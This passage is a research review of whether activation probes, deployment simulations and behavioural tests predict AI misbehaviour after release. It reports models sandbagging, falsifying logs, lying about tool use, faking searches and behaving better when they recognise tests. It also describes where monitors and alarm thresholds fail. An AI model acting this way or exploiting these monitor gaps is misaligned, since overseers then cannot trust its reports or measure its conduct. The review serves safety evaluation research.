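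Suppose 1,000 users ask for malware and the model refuses 950 of them. A probe that flags all 1,000 requests has correctly detected every harmful request, but if its flags are read as predictions that the model will write malware, 950 of them are wrong. Such a probe could still help a company find abusive accounts, and a probe that reads finished output could stop an answer before the user sees it. Most of the studies below concern these two kinds of probe, but only probes for future actions bear directly on predicting harmful behaviour.

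### Probes that read the request

Some of the best evidence for probes comes from work on inputs. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built probes to flag conversations in which a model's answer could lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They trained the probes on Llama 3.3 70B's activations for text written by GPT-4o. On six outside data sets, which included medical notes, mental-health data and records of tool use, the mean AUROC was above 0.91. Language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, fine-tuned for the same task, did about as well but needed roughly a million times as much computation. A probe needs little extra computation because the monitored model has already computed the activations.

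The probes did less well when false alarms had to be rare. At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. They suggest using a probe as a first filter that passes uncertain conversations to a larger model.

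Live traffic would probably be harder for the probe than these tests, because GPT-4o labelled the test conversations and the researchers discarded those it rated as ambiguous. The probe also reacted to single words. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not when the researchers removed "emergency".

Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the new setting improved the probes, and with more examples they outperformed a prompted Llama 3.3 70B. This is encouraging for input probes, because a developer can label a few dozen requests fairly easily. It helps less with rare misconduct by the model itself, since the developer may have no examples to label.

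Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found a larger problem when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Users sometimes give Gemini whole code repositories, and the longest test prompts had about a million tokens. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so they trained most of the probes only on short prompts. The table compares four of these designs.

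| How the probe combines its scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention pooling | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Trained with attention pooling, then used with maximums | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest attention-weighted average over any ten tokens in a row | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

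The mean fails because a short attack hardly changes it. If 100 harmful tokens score +10 and 900,000 harmless ones score −1, the mean is still about −1. Taking the maximum finds the attack, but with a million tokens, harmless text is also more likely to score high enough somewhere to look like an attack. The ten-token average largely avoids both problems.

No probe design did well everywhere. The ten-token design missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed when asked to classify the same conversations. Using the probe but passing its least certain 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower overall error than using either alone, although the error bars were wide.

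Kramár and colleagues report that these findings informed the probes Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. The study is therefore more relevant to deployment than most laboratory work, and its harmless test prompts included real user traffic. But the error rates come from prepared data sets, and they measure how often the probes misjudge whether a prompt is an attack, not whether Gemini would have helped with it.

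### Deception probes on new kinds of deception

The probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues come closer to the model's own conduct. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work. Researchers tell a model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, then supply the same factual statement as its response in both cases. The probe learns to tell which instruction the model received. It ignores the last five tokens, so in a sentence such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth" it can't simply check whether the ending is true.

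These probes had AUROCs above 0.96 on responses in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). Neither situation resembles the simple facts in the training data, so this is the strongest evidence that a deception probe can generalise. However, the probes scored responses that had already been written, so the result is about detecting deceptive output rather than predicting it.

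Natarajan and colleagues tried the same method on ten data sets with a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and got a mean AUROC of only 0.689. The AUROC was 0.984 when the model had to lie in a game, 0.518 for sandbagging, and 0.374, worse than guessing, for one part of the MASK honesty benchmark. The smaller model may explain some of the difference from the original results.

Probes trained on examples from each test set reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the answers, but the original probe used the wrong direction. To find out why, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The choice of honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice among three layers explained 2.7%. In a repeat on Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

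Natarajan and colleagues recommend matching the probe to the kind of deception a developer is worried about. Choosing one probe on separate validation data raised the mean AUROC to 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each data set raised it to 0.797, but they chose using the test results, which inflates the score. A developer who doesn't know what form a model's deception will take couldn't choose a probe that way.

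Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a probe on deception in role-play and tested it on three other data sets. The AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two versions of the insider-trading scenario and 0.606 on sandbagging. They then split the activations into 100 principal components, the directions along which the training activations varied most. Using only about 14 of these components raised the sandbagging AUROC to 0.832, although the probe's weights were still trained on the role-play data.

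However, finding the right components required labelled sandbagging examples. When a language model instead chose components by reading examples from the role-play data, the AUROC on sandbagging rose only from 0.606 to 0.662. The same method worked much better on the harder insider-trading data set, where the AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.881. It may therefore be possible to improve generalisation without examples from the new setting, but the gain was small on sandbagging, where the probe's initial score was lower.

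A probe may even rank answers the wrong way round in a new setting. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* tested probes on false answers about simple facts and then on the MASK benchmark. On the largest Gemma 3 model, the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.147, so honest answers usually scored higher than deceptive ones. Reversing the sign of the score would raise the AUROC to 0.853, but a developer would need labelled examples to know to do this.

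More varied training can fix some of these failures. That model's original probe performed at chance when the writing style changed. After retraining on data that included four of the styles, the probe had a mean AUROC of 0.983 on four others. This is good evidence that probes are not inherently fragile, though a new style is a much smaller change than a new kind of deception.

In the same experiments, between 29% and 41% of the responses labelled "deceptive" were in fact correct, because the model had answered truthfully despite an instruction to lie. The probe separated these from honest responses just as well as it separated the real lies. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.999 for the truthful answers and 0.998 for the lies. The probe may have detected an intention to deceive that the model didn't act on, or only the instruction itself. Either way, its score didn't distinguish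 lies from truthful answers given despite the instruction.

### What a forecast has to specify

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) examines when a probe's score can justify an alarm about an agent. Gao argues that a claim about a monitor has no definite meaning until the researcher specifies eight things, which together form an "Operational Validity Contract". The table shows how they apply to AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carrying out a user's task finds malicious instructions in a tool's output.

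| Field | What the researcher has to fix | In the AgentDojo test |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The event that the score should predict | The agent carries out the malicious instruction |
| Observability | What a monitor without activations could see at that moment | Everything visible up to the tool output with the instruction |
| Identity | What must not appear in both training and test data | The same user task |
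| Timing | When the monitor reads the model | At the agent's first step after it receives the instruction |
| Unit | What counts as one case | One security case, which the agent attempts ten times |
| Comparator | What the probe has to beat | A monitor that uses the visible text and forecasts by a larger model |
| Calibration | Which cases set the threshold | Separate cases, with no test results |
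| Cost | What monitoring, reviews and interventions cost | Partly measured for computing, unmeasured for reviews and interventions |

The contract makes it harder to present a result about one target as evidence about another. For example, if a researcher takes the probe reading after an action instead of before it, the result is a detection rather than a forecast and needs different evidence.

Gao then distinguishes three levels of claim:

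- **Representation accessibility** means that a probe fixed in advance ranks new cases well.
- **Restricted predictive value** means that activations also add something to a capable monitor that sees only the information visible at the same moment.
- **Alarm-policy validity** means that a threshold fixed on separate cases catches enough of the positive cases and keeps false alarms within a stated budget. This level also requires enough test cases and a statement of costs.

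Gao's scheme treats whether acting on the alarm prevents harm as a separate question, as medicine does with utility. Even the highest level would not amount to clinical validation if all the outcomes came from a benchmark.

### Four tests of ranking and alarms

Gao applied the scheme to four settings. The first reuses high-stakes inputs from McKenzie and colleagues, so it doesn't involve forecasting what a model will do. In the second, the task is to predict, before Llama 3.2 3B writes anything, whether it will refuse a request. In the third, AgentDojo, the task is to predict whether a Qwen2.5 7B agent will carry out a malicious instruction. In the fourth, ST-WebAgentBench, it is to predict whether an agent will fail at tasks in SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer records.

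In each setting, Gao compared a monitor without activations, an activation probe and a combination of the two. The thresholds were meant to keep the false-alarm rate below 5% or 10%, with 95% confidence. Each entry in the last two columns gives the share of positive cases caught, then the share of negative cases wrongly flagged.

| Setting | Monitor | AUROC | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
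| High-stakes inputs | Text | 0.940 | 37.8% / 0.3% | 66.6% / 5.0% |
| | Activations | 0.945 | 50.0% / 1.0% | 64.6% / 2.0% |
| | Both | 0.957 | 64.2% / 0.7% | 74.2% / 2.3% |
| Refusals | Text | 0.899 | 61.3% / 4.7% | 74.1% / 11.8% |
| | Activations | 0.934 | 71.9% / 1.8% | 77.8% / 8.7% |
| | Both | 0.935 | 71.9% / 2.4% | 78.2% / 9.1% |
| AgentDojo | Text | 0.786 | 5.3% / 2.7% | 57.9% / 20.0% |
| | Activations | 0.803 | 5.3% / 0.0% | 52.6% / 18.7% |
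| | Both | 0.799 | 2.6% / 0.0% | 57.9% / 20.0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Text | 0.850 | No threshold | No threshold |
| | Activations | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |
| | Both | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

A probe can have a high AUROC and still be useless as an alarm, because when few false alarms are allowed, the threshold depends on the few highest-scoring harmless runs. Suppose a probe scores 100 harmless runs, and six of them score higher than every harmful run. If the harmful runs all score higher than the other 94, the AUROC is 0.94. But any threshold low enough to catch a harmful run also raises at least six false alarms, so if only five are allowed, the probe can't catch any harmful runs.

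In Gao's settings, probes that ranked cases well failed to make good alarms for three reasons. Some settings had too few independent negative cases to set a threshold (support). In others, a threshold that kept false alarms low also missed many positive cases (separation). A threshold that met the false-alarm limit on calibration cases sometimes exceeded it on new ones (transport).

**Refusals.** The activation probe missed refusals mainly because it didn't separate them well enough from negative requests. The calibration data contained 372 negative requests, enough to set both thresholds, and the probe stayed within both false-alarm budgets. At the 5% budget, it caught 71.9% of refusals. A less cautious threshold, without the 95% guarantee, would have caught only 74.8%, so more calibration data wouldn't have helped much. At the 10% budget, the less cautious threshold caught 81.3% but raised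 false alarms on 11.4% of negative requests, so the limited calibration data mattered more there.

Of the 969 test requests, 207 also appeared in the training data. The probe still caught 70.7% of refusals at the 5% budget on the other 762, so the overlap doesn't explain the result. Of the four settings, this one gives the best evidence that activations can predict what a model is about to do. However, a refusal is often the safe outcome, and predicting one is different from predicting sabotage or deception.

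**High-stakes inputs.** The probe stayed well within its false-alarm limits but missed a large share of the high-stakes inputs, so Gao's diagnosis again points to poor separation between high-stakes and other inputs. The small calibration set may also explain some of the misses. It had only 69 negative inputs, so the 5% threshold had to equal the highest score among them, and only 1.0% of the negative test inputs set off the activation alarm. A larger calibration set might have justified a lower threshold.

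**AgentDojo.** At the 5% false-alarm budget, the main activation probe failed because it separated positive from negative cases poorly. It raised no false alarms in the 75 negative cases but caught only two of the 38 positive ones. At the 10% budget it caught 20 of the 38, but it raised false alarms in 14 of the 75 negative cases, a rate of 18.7%. A rate at least that high would have a probability of about 0.2% if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. The threshold therefore did not carry over from the calibration cases to the test cases, even though the agent, the attack and the software stayed the same.

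A second probe, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% budget. These two figures aren't directly comparable, although Gao's abstract pairs them. The AUROC measures how well the probe ranked single runs, while the 38 are cases that the agent attempted up to ten times. Gao makes this point in a caption elsewhere in the paper. The main probe allows a fairer comparison because both of its figures are for cases. It had an AUROC of 0.803 and caught two of the 38.

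The ST-WebAgentBench test failed because it had too few independent negative cases, so separation and transport could not be measured. A guarantee needs at least 59 such cases at the 5% budget and 29 at the 10% budget, but Gao had only 23. The monitor therefore set no threshold and raised no alarms, so reporting a false-alarm rate of zero would have been misleading.

Gao places the high-stakes inputs and refusals at the level of restricted predictive value, and AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench at the level of representation accessibility. No setting reached alarm-policy validity, partly because a monitor had to catch at least 80% of positive cases at both budgets, a strict requirement that Gao says isn't a universal standard. A probe that catches 72% of refusals with 1.8% false alarms could still be quite useful as a first filter.

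One exploratory experiment suggests that choosing probes by AUROC can mean picking the worse one. Gao retrained the refusal probe for performance at false-alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but with a false-alarm budget of 10% it caught 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8%, and its false-alarm rate was 6.7% instead of 8.7%. However, Gao had already seen the test results, and a separate version for the 5% budget did worse than the original, catching 57.4% of refusals instead of 71.9%.

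### Do activations add anything to the text?

A model computes its activations from its input text, so a monitor with access to all of that text can't get any further information from the activations about what the model will do. In principle, an unlimited text monitor could reproduce the activations and run the probe itself. In practice, a probe may still do better than a text monitor, because the language model has already extracted much of what matters from the text.

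Adding activations to the text monitor helped in two settings. At the 5% budget, it raised the share of high-stakes inputs caught by 26.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15.3 to 42.7), and the gain for refusals was 10.6 points (7.5 to 13.9). At the 10% budget, the gain was 7.6 points for high-stakes inputs, which was compatible with no gain, and 4.1 points for refusals.

On AgentDojo, adding activations to the text monitor brought no measurable improvement. At the 10% budget, the combined monitor and the text monitor caught the same 22 positive cases, and each raised 15 false alarms. Gao had a warning of this from the training cases, where the text monitor had a slightly higher AUROC than the activations (0.902 against 0.892). On ST-WebAgentBench, the combined monitor's AUROC was higher by 0.021, but the confidence interval included zero (−0.010 to 0.057).

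For refusals and both agent tests, the text monitor had an advantage in compute because it included forecasts from Qwen 14B, a model at least twice as large as the one it was monitoring. In Gao's measurements, recording one layer's activations added less than 0.1% to the 7B agent's running time. A probe that only matches such a text monitor could therefore still be the better choice for screening every step an agent takes. For high-stakes inputs, by contrast, the text monitor used only features of the wording, so a stronger one might have reduced the gain from activations.

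### How much weight the agent tests can bear

The agent results are early evidence from a single author. Both agent tests probed one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, and the AgentDojo test included only one type of attack. The settings weren't a random sample of tasks, so the results don't show how often probes fail in general.

The samples were also small. Before seeing the results, Gao set a minimum of 40 positive AgentDojo cases, but got 38. ST-WebAgentBench had 28 negative test cases when the plan required 29. Gao labelled both tests as having insufficient support instead of adding cases afterwards, which makes the results easier to trust. The observed detection rate was 5.3% (two of 38 cases), but the exact 95% confidence interval is 0.6% to 17.8%, so the true rate could be several times the observed one.

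The figures also depend heavily on counting ten attempts as one case. Gao reanalysed the data as if the agent had made only one attempt, using each of the ten random seeds in turn. At the 10% budget, the text monitor's detection rate ranged from 5% to 94% depending on the seed, and the combined monitor's from 0% to 96%. At the 5% budget, every detection came from tasks in the messaging program Slack, so the average doesn't show that all attacks in the rest of the benchmark were missed.

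Even with these limits, the study shows that a respectable AUROC for future actions doesn't guarantee a working alarm. It doesn't rule one out, since the refusal results are much better than the AgentDojo results, and a larger model, more training cases or a different layer might give different results.

### Activation classifiers in deployed models

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (2026) describes activation classifiers that run on two of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. OpenAI trains the classifiers separately for each model.

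In higher-risk uses, the classifiers monitor the model while it writes. If the activations suggest that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the text sent to the user while a separate check examines the content. It blocks the response if the check confirms harm and otherwise resumes. Activation classifiers also help identify conversations about biology or cybersecurity, which then go to a second model that reasons about whether the response breaks OpenAI's policy.

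The system card reports that the whole system caught 94.8% of the biology examples in its evaluation set and 80.6% of the cybersecurity examples. These figures don't measure the activation classifiers alone, because the system also includes ordinary text classifiers and the reasoning model. The results table gives no false-alarm rate. The evaluation set contains difficult cases, some from real traffic and some synthetic, so the figures don't estimate the share of all harmful conversations the system catches.

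These figures also measure how well the classifier detects harmful content, not how well it predicts the model's conduct. Pausing mid-response does involve a short forecast, since the classifier reacts to what the model "may be about to generate". OpenAI could test that forecast by counting how often the separate check confirms harm after a pause, but its section on monitor performance doesn't report this. Even a high success rate wouldn't show that the classifier could predict a model sabotaging its own task, because the forecast concerns help that a user has usually asked for.

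None of these studies compares probe scores from real deployment with later incidents. The companies that run the probes could do so, but their safeguards make the results hard to interpret. If an alarm blocks a response, nobody learns whether the response would have caused harm, and usually nobody investigates responses that raise no alarm.

One partial solution is to store the scores and check them when an incident comes to light another way, such as through a complaint or investigation. This would show how many known incidents the probe had flagged in advance. OpenAI's evaluation set goes some way towards this by including conversations from its investigations team. But the system card combines them with other examples and reports only how well the whole system detected harmful content, so the results don't show whether an activation score gave any warning before the harm occurred.

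## Do behavioural tests predict what a model does after release?

A behavioural test is easier to check against deployment than a probe is, because a judge can score test responses and real ones in the same way. OpenAI has made this check for several ChatGPT models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often new models would misbehave and compared the forecasts with the rates they measured after release.

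### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Most behavioural tests use scenarios that someone wrote, or prompts that someone chose because earlier models failed on them. A model that fails on 16% of such prompts might fail on 1 in 1,000 ordinary requests or 1 in 100,000. OpenAI's method, Deployment Simulation, starts from ordinary conversations instead:

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each message and everything before it, and delete the reply and everything after it.
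2. The candidate model writes a new reply to each message.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. A language-model judge with fixed instructions counts each known kind of misbehaviour. If it flags 20 of 100,000 replies, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.
5. If OpenAI releases the candidate, the same judge scores its real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

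The method simulates only one reply per conversation, so it leaves out how users would respond to the new model. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but describe those experiments as preliminary.

The study covered the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study excluded business accounts, OpenAI's coding product and any conversation with an attached file. The judge checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims of having finished a task.

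The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before they first looked at the outcomes on 21 April.

### Predicting the direction of a change

When the real rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. Challenging Prompts, a test that OpenAI uses in launch decisions, predicted it correctly 54% of the time. That test consists of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved.

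These percentages represent 12 correct out of 13 cases for the simulation and 7 out of the same 13 for Challenging Prompts. The exact 95% confidence interval for the simulation's accuracy is 64% to 99.8%. The two methods disagreed in five cases, and the simulation was right each time. If the methods were equally good and the cases independent, one method would be right in all five disagreements about 6% of the time. Only four of the 13 cases involve GPT-5.4, the one model with blinded forecasts. The simulation got all four right and Challenging Prompts got two.

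Three of the five disagreements concern extremist content. No model gave an unsafe response to the Challenging Prompts about extremism, so that test predicted no change, and Williams and colleagues counted this prediction as wrong. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. The other two disagreements concern help with violent crime. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe responses to Challenging Prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in production fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies.

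A developer can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Across all 27 comparable cases, including those where the rate hardly changed, the simulation was right in 20 (74%) and Challenging Prompts in 16 (59%), a much smaller advantage than 92% against 54%.

### Predicting the rate

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all forecasts. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, a forecast with the median error would be about 15 or 6.7. Some errors were much larger. The table shows six of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

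| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted almost exactly the tripling in the rate of lying about tools, which is impressive. The worst failure was the forecast for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast rate was below GPT-5.2's and about 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

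A forecast is only useful if it is more accurate than a simpler one, and the simplest is to assume that the new model will behave like the old one. The simulation was more accurate than this baseline in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would do better overall, but the results did not support this (p = 0.66).

Calculations from the published rates for GPT-5.4 give a median error of about 1.5 both for the simulation and for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation with the real rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the old rates. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 across all three model changes, but such a correlation is high mostly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so it doesn't show that a test can predict what will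 change with a new model.

The simulation predicted the new rate better than the old rate did in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This pattern favours the simulation less than it seems to, because using the old rate means forecasting no change, which is bound to do badly in categories chosen because they changed. Still, the old rate can never reveal a new problem, and the simulation gave a clear warning of lying about tools.

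The overall result depends heavily on a few common categories because of how the registered test scores a forecast. If the judge flags K of N real replies and the forecast rate was p, the score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

and lower is better. An error of a given proportion costs more when the misbehaviour is common. The poor forecast for fabricated facts outweighed the simulation's total advantage in all the other categories combined. Leaving out that category would reverse the result, but leaving out lying about tools would make it worse, and there is no good reason to drop either.

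The simulation did better in the comparison with Challenging Prompts, where it forecast rates more accurately in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). However, the researchers found an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes, and correcting it made the baseline stronger, so they don't present this result as confirmatory. The p-value was 0.13 with the forecasts made before the release.

### Where the errors came from

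Williams and colleagues separated error caused by the simulation from error caused by a change in the conversations. They first had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own deployment. The model and the users were the same, so any difference between its simulated and real replies had to come from the simulation. To isolate the effect of a change in the conversations, they then compared GPT-5.4's simulated replies to its own users with its simulated replies to GPT-5.2's users.

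Most of the large errors came from the simulation. With a perfect copy of the production environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they didn't generate replies with the same software that serves ChatGPT, which they have since fixed. If they are right, later forecasts should be noticeably better, but the study doesn't test this on a new release.

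Tools are harder to copy because a coding agent may make hundreds of calls that read or change files, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

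They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge built on GPT-5.4 saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation lacked the extra information, and 49.5% of the time when the simulation had all of it. Random guessing would give 50%.

A session that the judge finds realistic may still give an inaccurate rate of misbehaviour, because the judge could miss a small difference that matters to the agent. The judge, GPT-5.4, also simulated the tools, so it may have the same blind spots in both roles. Comparing rates is a more direct check, and GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often in simulated sessions as in real ones. The researchers also forecast that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but they don't report real rates for GPT-5.5 to compare with the forecast.

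### The same judge on both sides

GPT-5 Thinking judged both the simulated replies and the real ones. This makes the comparison consistent, but it also means the study tests how well the simulation predicts the judge's verdicts. If the judge misses half of all lies in both sets, the forecast can match the measured rate perfectly even though both are half the true rates.

False alarms can make a poor forecast look good. Suppose the true rate is 5 per 100,000 in the simulation and 10 in production, so the forecast is wrong by a factor of 2. If the judge also flags 50 harmless replies per 100,000 in both sets, the measured rates are 55 and 60, and the error appears to be only 9%. Having people check a sample of flagged and unflagged replies from each set would help to reveal this. OpenAI had validated the judges for earlier system cards, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the judges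 may be imperfect. For the misalignment categories, the judge also reads the model's chain of thought, but it could still miss deception that the model doesn't write down.

OpenAI supplied the conversations, the judge and the analysis, and it has an interest in showing that its safety tests work. The public registration gives some protection against bias, as does the researchers' openness about their corrections, one of which removed an error that had favoured their own method. But outsiders can't repeat the main study without OpenAI's private data.

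Outside auditors can make less accurate forecasts by replaying public conversations instead of private ones. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with each of three models. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, only modestly better than chance. An outside auditor could use this method to compare companies' models, but would still need the companies' production data to check the forecasts.

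Even with an independent judge, the study would measure misbehaviour in replies, not harm to users. Some of the categories, such as claiming real-world experiences, are usually minor. But the study is much closer to clinical validation than a comparison between two laboratory tests would be, because it measures what the released model did with real users. Its results apply to fairly common misbehaviour in chat. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and ordinary conversations give a model few opportunities for sabotage.

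The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has been tested on only one known case, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The audit was run afterwards on a simulation of that release and detected the behaviour. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new. This is reassuring only if the audit would have detected a new problem, and detecting one fairly common behaviour is limited evidence that it would.

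### Tests that the model recognises

A behavioural test can give repeatable results because the model detects the test every time. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test. Test-retest and parallel-forms reliability would both be excellent, because evaluators could change the seed, the judge and the wording and still see the same good behaviour, as long as every version looked like a test.

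If a model suspects a test in a share q of cases, its overall rate of misbehaviour is

rate = q × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − q) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose a model misbehaves 0.1% of the time when it suspects it is being tested and 4% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 99% of test scenarios and 5% of real conversations, it will misbehave in about 0.14% of tests and 3.8% of real conversations. The tests would underestimate the rate of misbehaviour in real conversations by a factor of about 27.

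Current models can often distinguish tests from real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. OpenAI reports 5.1% for simulated deployments. The model's reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

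Thinking about being tested unprompted was rarer than recognising a test when asked. GPT-5.2 wrote that someone was testing its alignment in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the group of alignment tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations. Simulated deployments, which replay real conversations, were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on all three measures. This is good evidence that replaying conversations removes most of the cues that a model is being tested. Replaying them doesn't solve the problem for sabotage or power-seeking, because real examples are so rare that evaluators usually have to build a scenario.

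In a March 2026 study of "metagaming", OpenAI examined how this awareness develops. Metagaming is reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model, outside the story of the scenario. The researchers tested versions of o3 from a training stage that rewarded it for solving problems, before any safety training. Over this stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though the training included no such tests. In at least one scenario, metagaming increased while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain all of the rise.

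Safety training had very different effects in different scenarios. In one where the model could falsify a log to avoid a penalty, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7% and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The training may have worked, or the model might have learned to think about the test without writing it down. The researchers say they can't yet distinguish between these explanations. The improvement should carry over to deployment under the first explanation, but may not under the second.

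Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In another scenario, the model learned that a high score on a set of questions would prevent its deployment. After safety training, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples, and misbehaviour, mainly deliberate underperformance, from 1.7% to 10.8%. A model may also guess wrongly what the evaluator wants. An evaluator therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming that the real rate of misbehaviour is higher than the measured rate.

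### One sentence about alignment

The studies of GPT-5.2 and o3 measured awareness but did not control it. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) compared prompts that differed only in one sentence at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values".

Chupilkin asked 20 models to act as a country's leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The prompt described each of five things as high or low: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times with the sentence and ten times without it, for 12,800 ratings in total.

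The sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, a fall of 13.4 points (95% confidence interval 10.7 to 16.2). All 20 models gave lower ratings. Gemini 3.5 Flash changed least, by 5.4 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rating fell from 26.8 to 0.06. An evaluator who tested Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview only with the sentence would have got a rating of almost zero nearly every time, and might have taken this consistency for a firm aversion to war.

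The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. The chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models without the sentence, but when it was included, civilian victims had the largest effect for 12. Because the ratings were squeezed towards zero, Chupilkin rescaled them before comparing the effects. After rescaling, the effect of a high chance of success fell from 1.14 to 0.79 standard deviations, and the effect of high domestic support from 0.60 to 0.30. The effect of civilian victims was 0.81 without the sentence and 0.88 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. On average, the sentence mainly reduced the effect of reasons for war, and there is little evidence that it increased the effect of civilian victims.

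This is strong evidence that announcing a test can change the result, but less clear evidence about evaluation awareness. The sentence mentions human values as well as a test, and a model might take it as an instruction to apply those values. Chupilkin acknowledges that the design can't separate the effects of "tested", "alignment" and "human values". A version that asked the models to consider human values without mentioning a test would help. The study also had no data on how the models behave in deployment, so it can't show which set of ratings is closer to that behaviour.

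### Benchmarks without deployment outcomes

Without data on how models behave after release, researchers can check whether a test gives worse scores to models deliberately trained to misbehave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained such models for another reason, to learn whether training on text about badly behaved AI makes a model behave badly. Their results also show that this kind of check is hard to interpret.

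One study trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied what the training text said about AI. One model's training text included extra documents about misaligned AI, which made up about 1% of the total, and another's included a similar amount about well-behaved AI. The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option.

| Training text | Misaligned answers, questions that matched the extra documents | Misaligned answers, held-out questions |
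|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Extra text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

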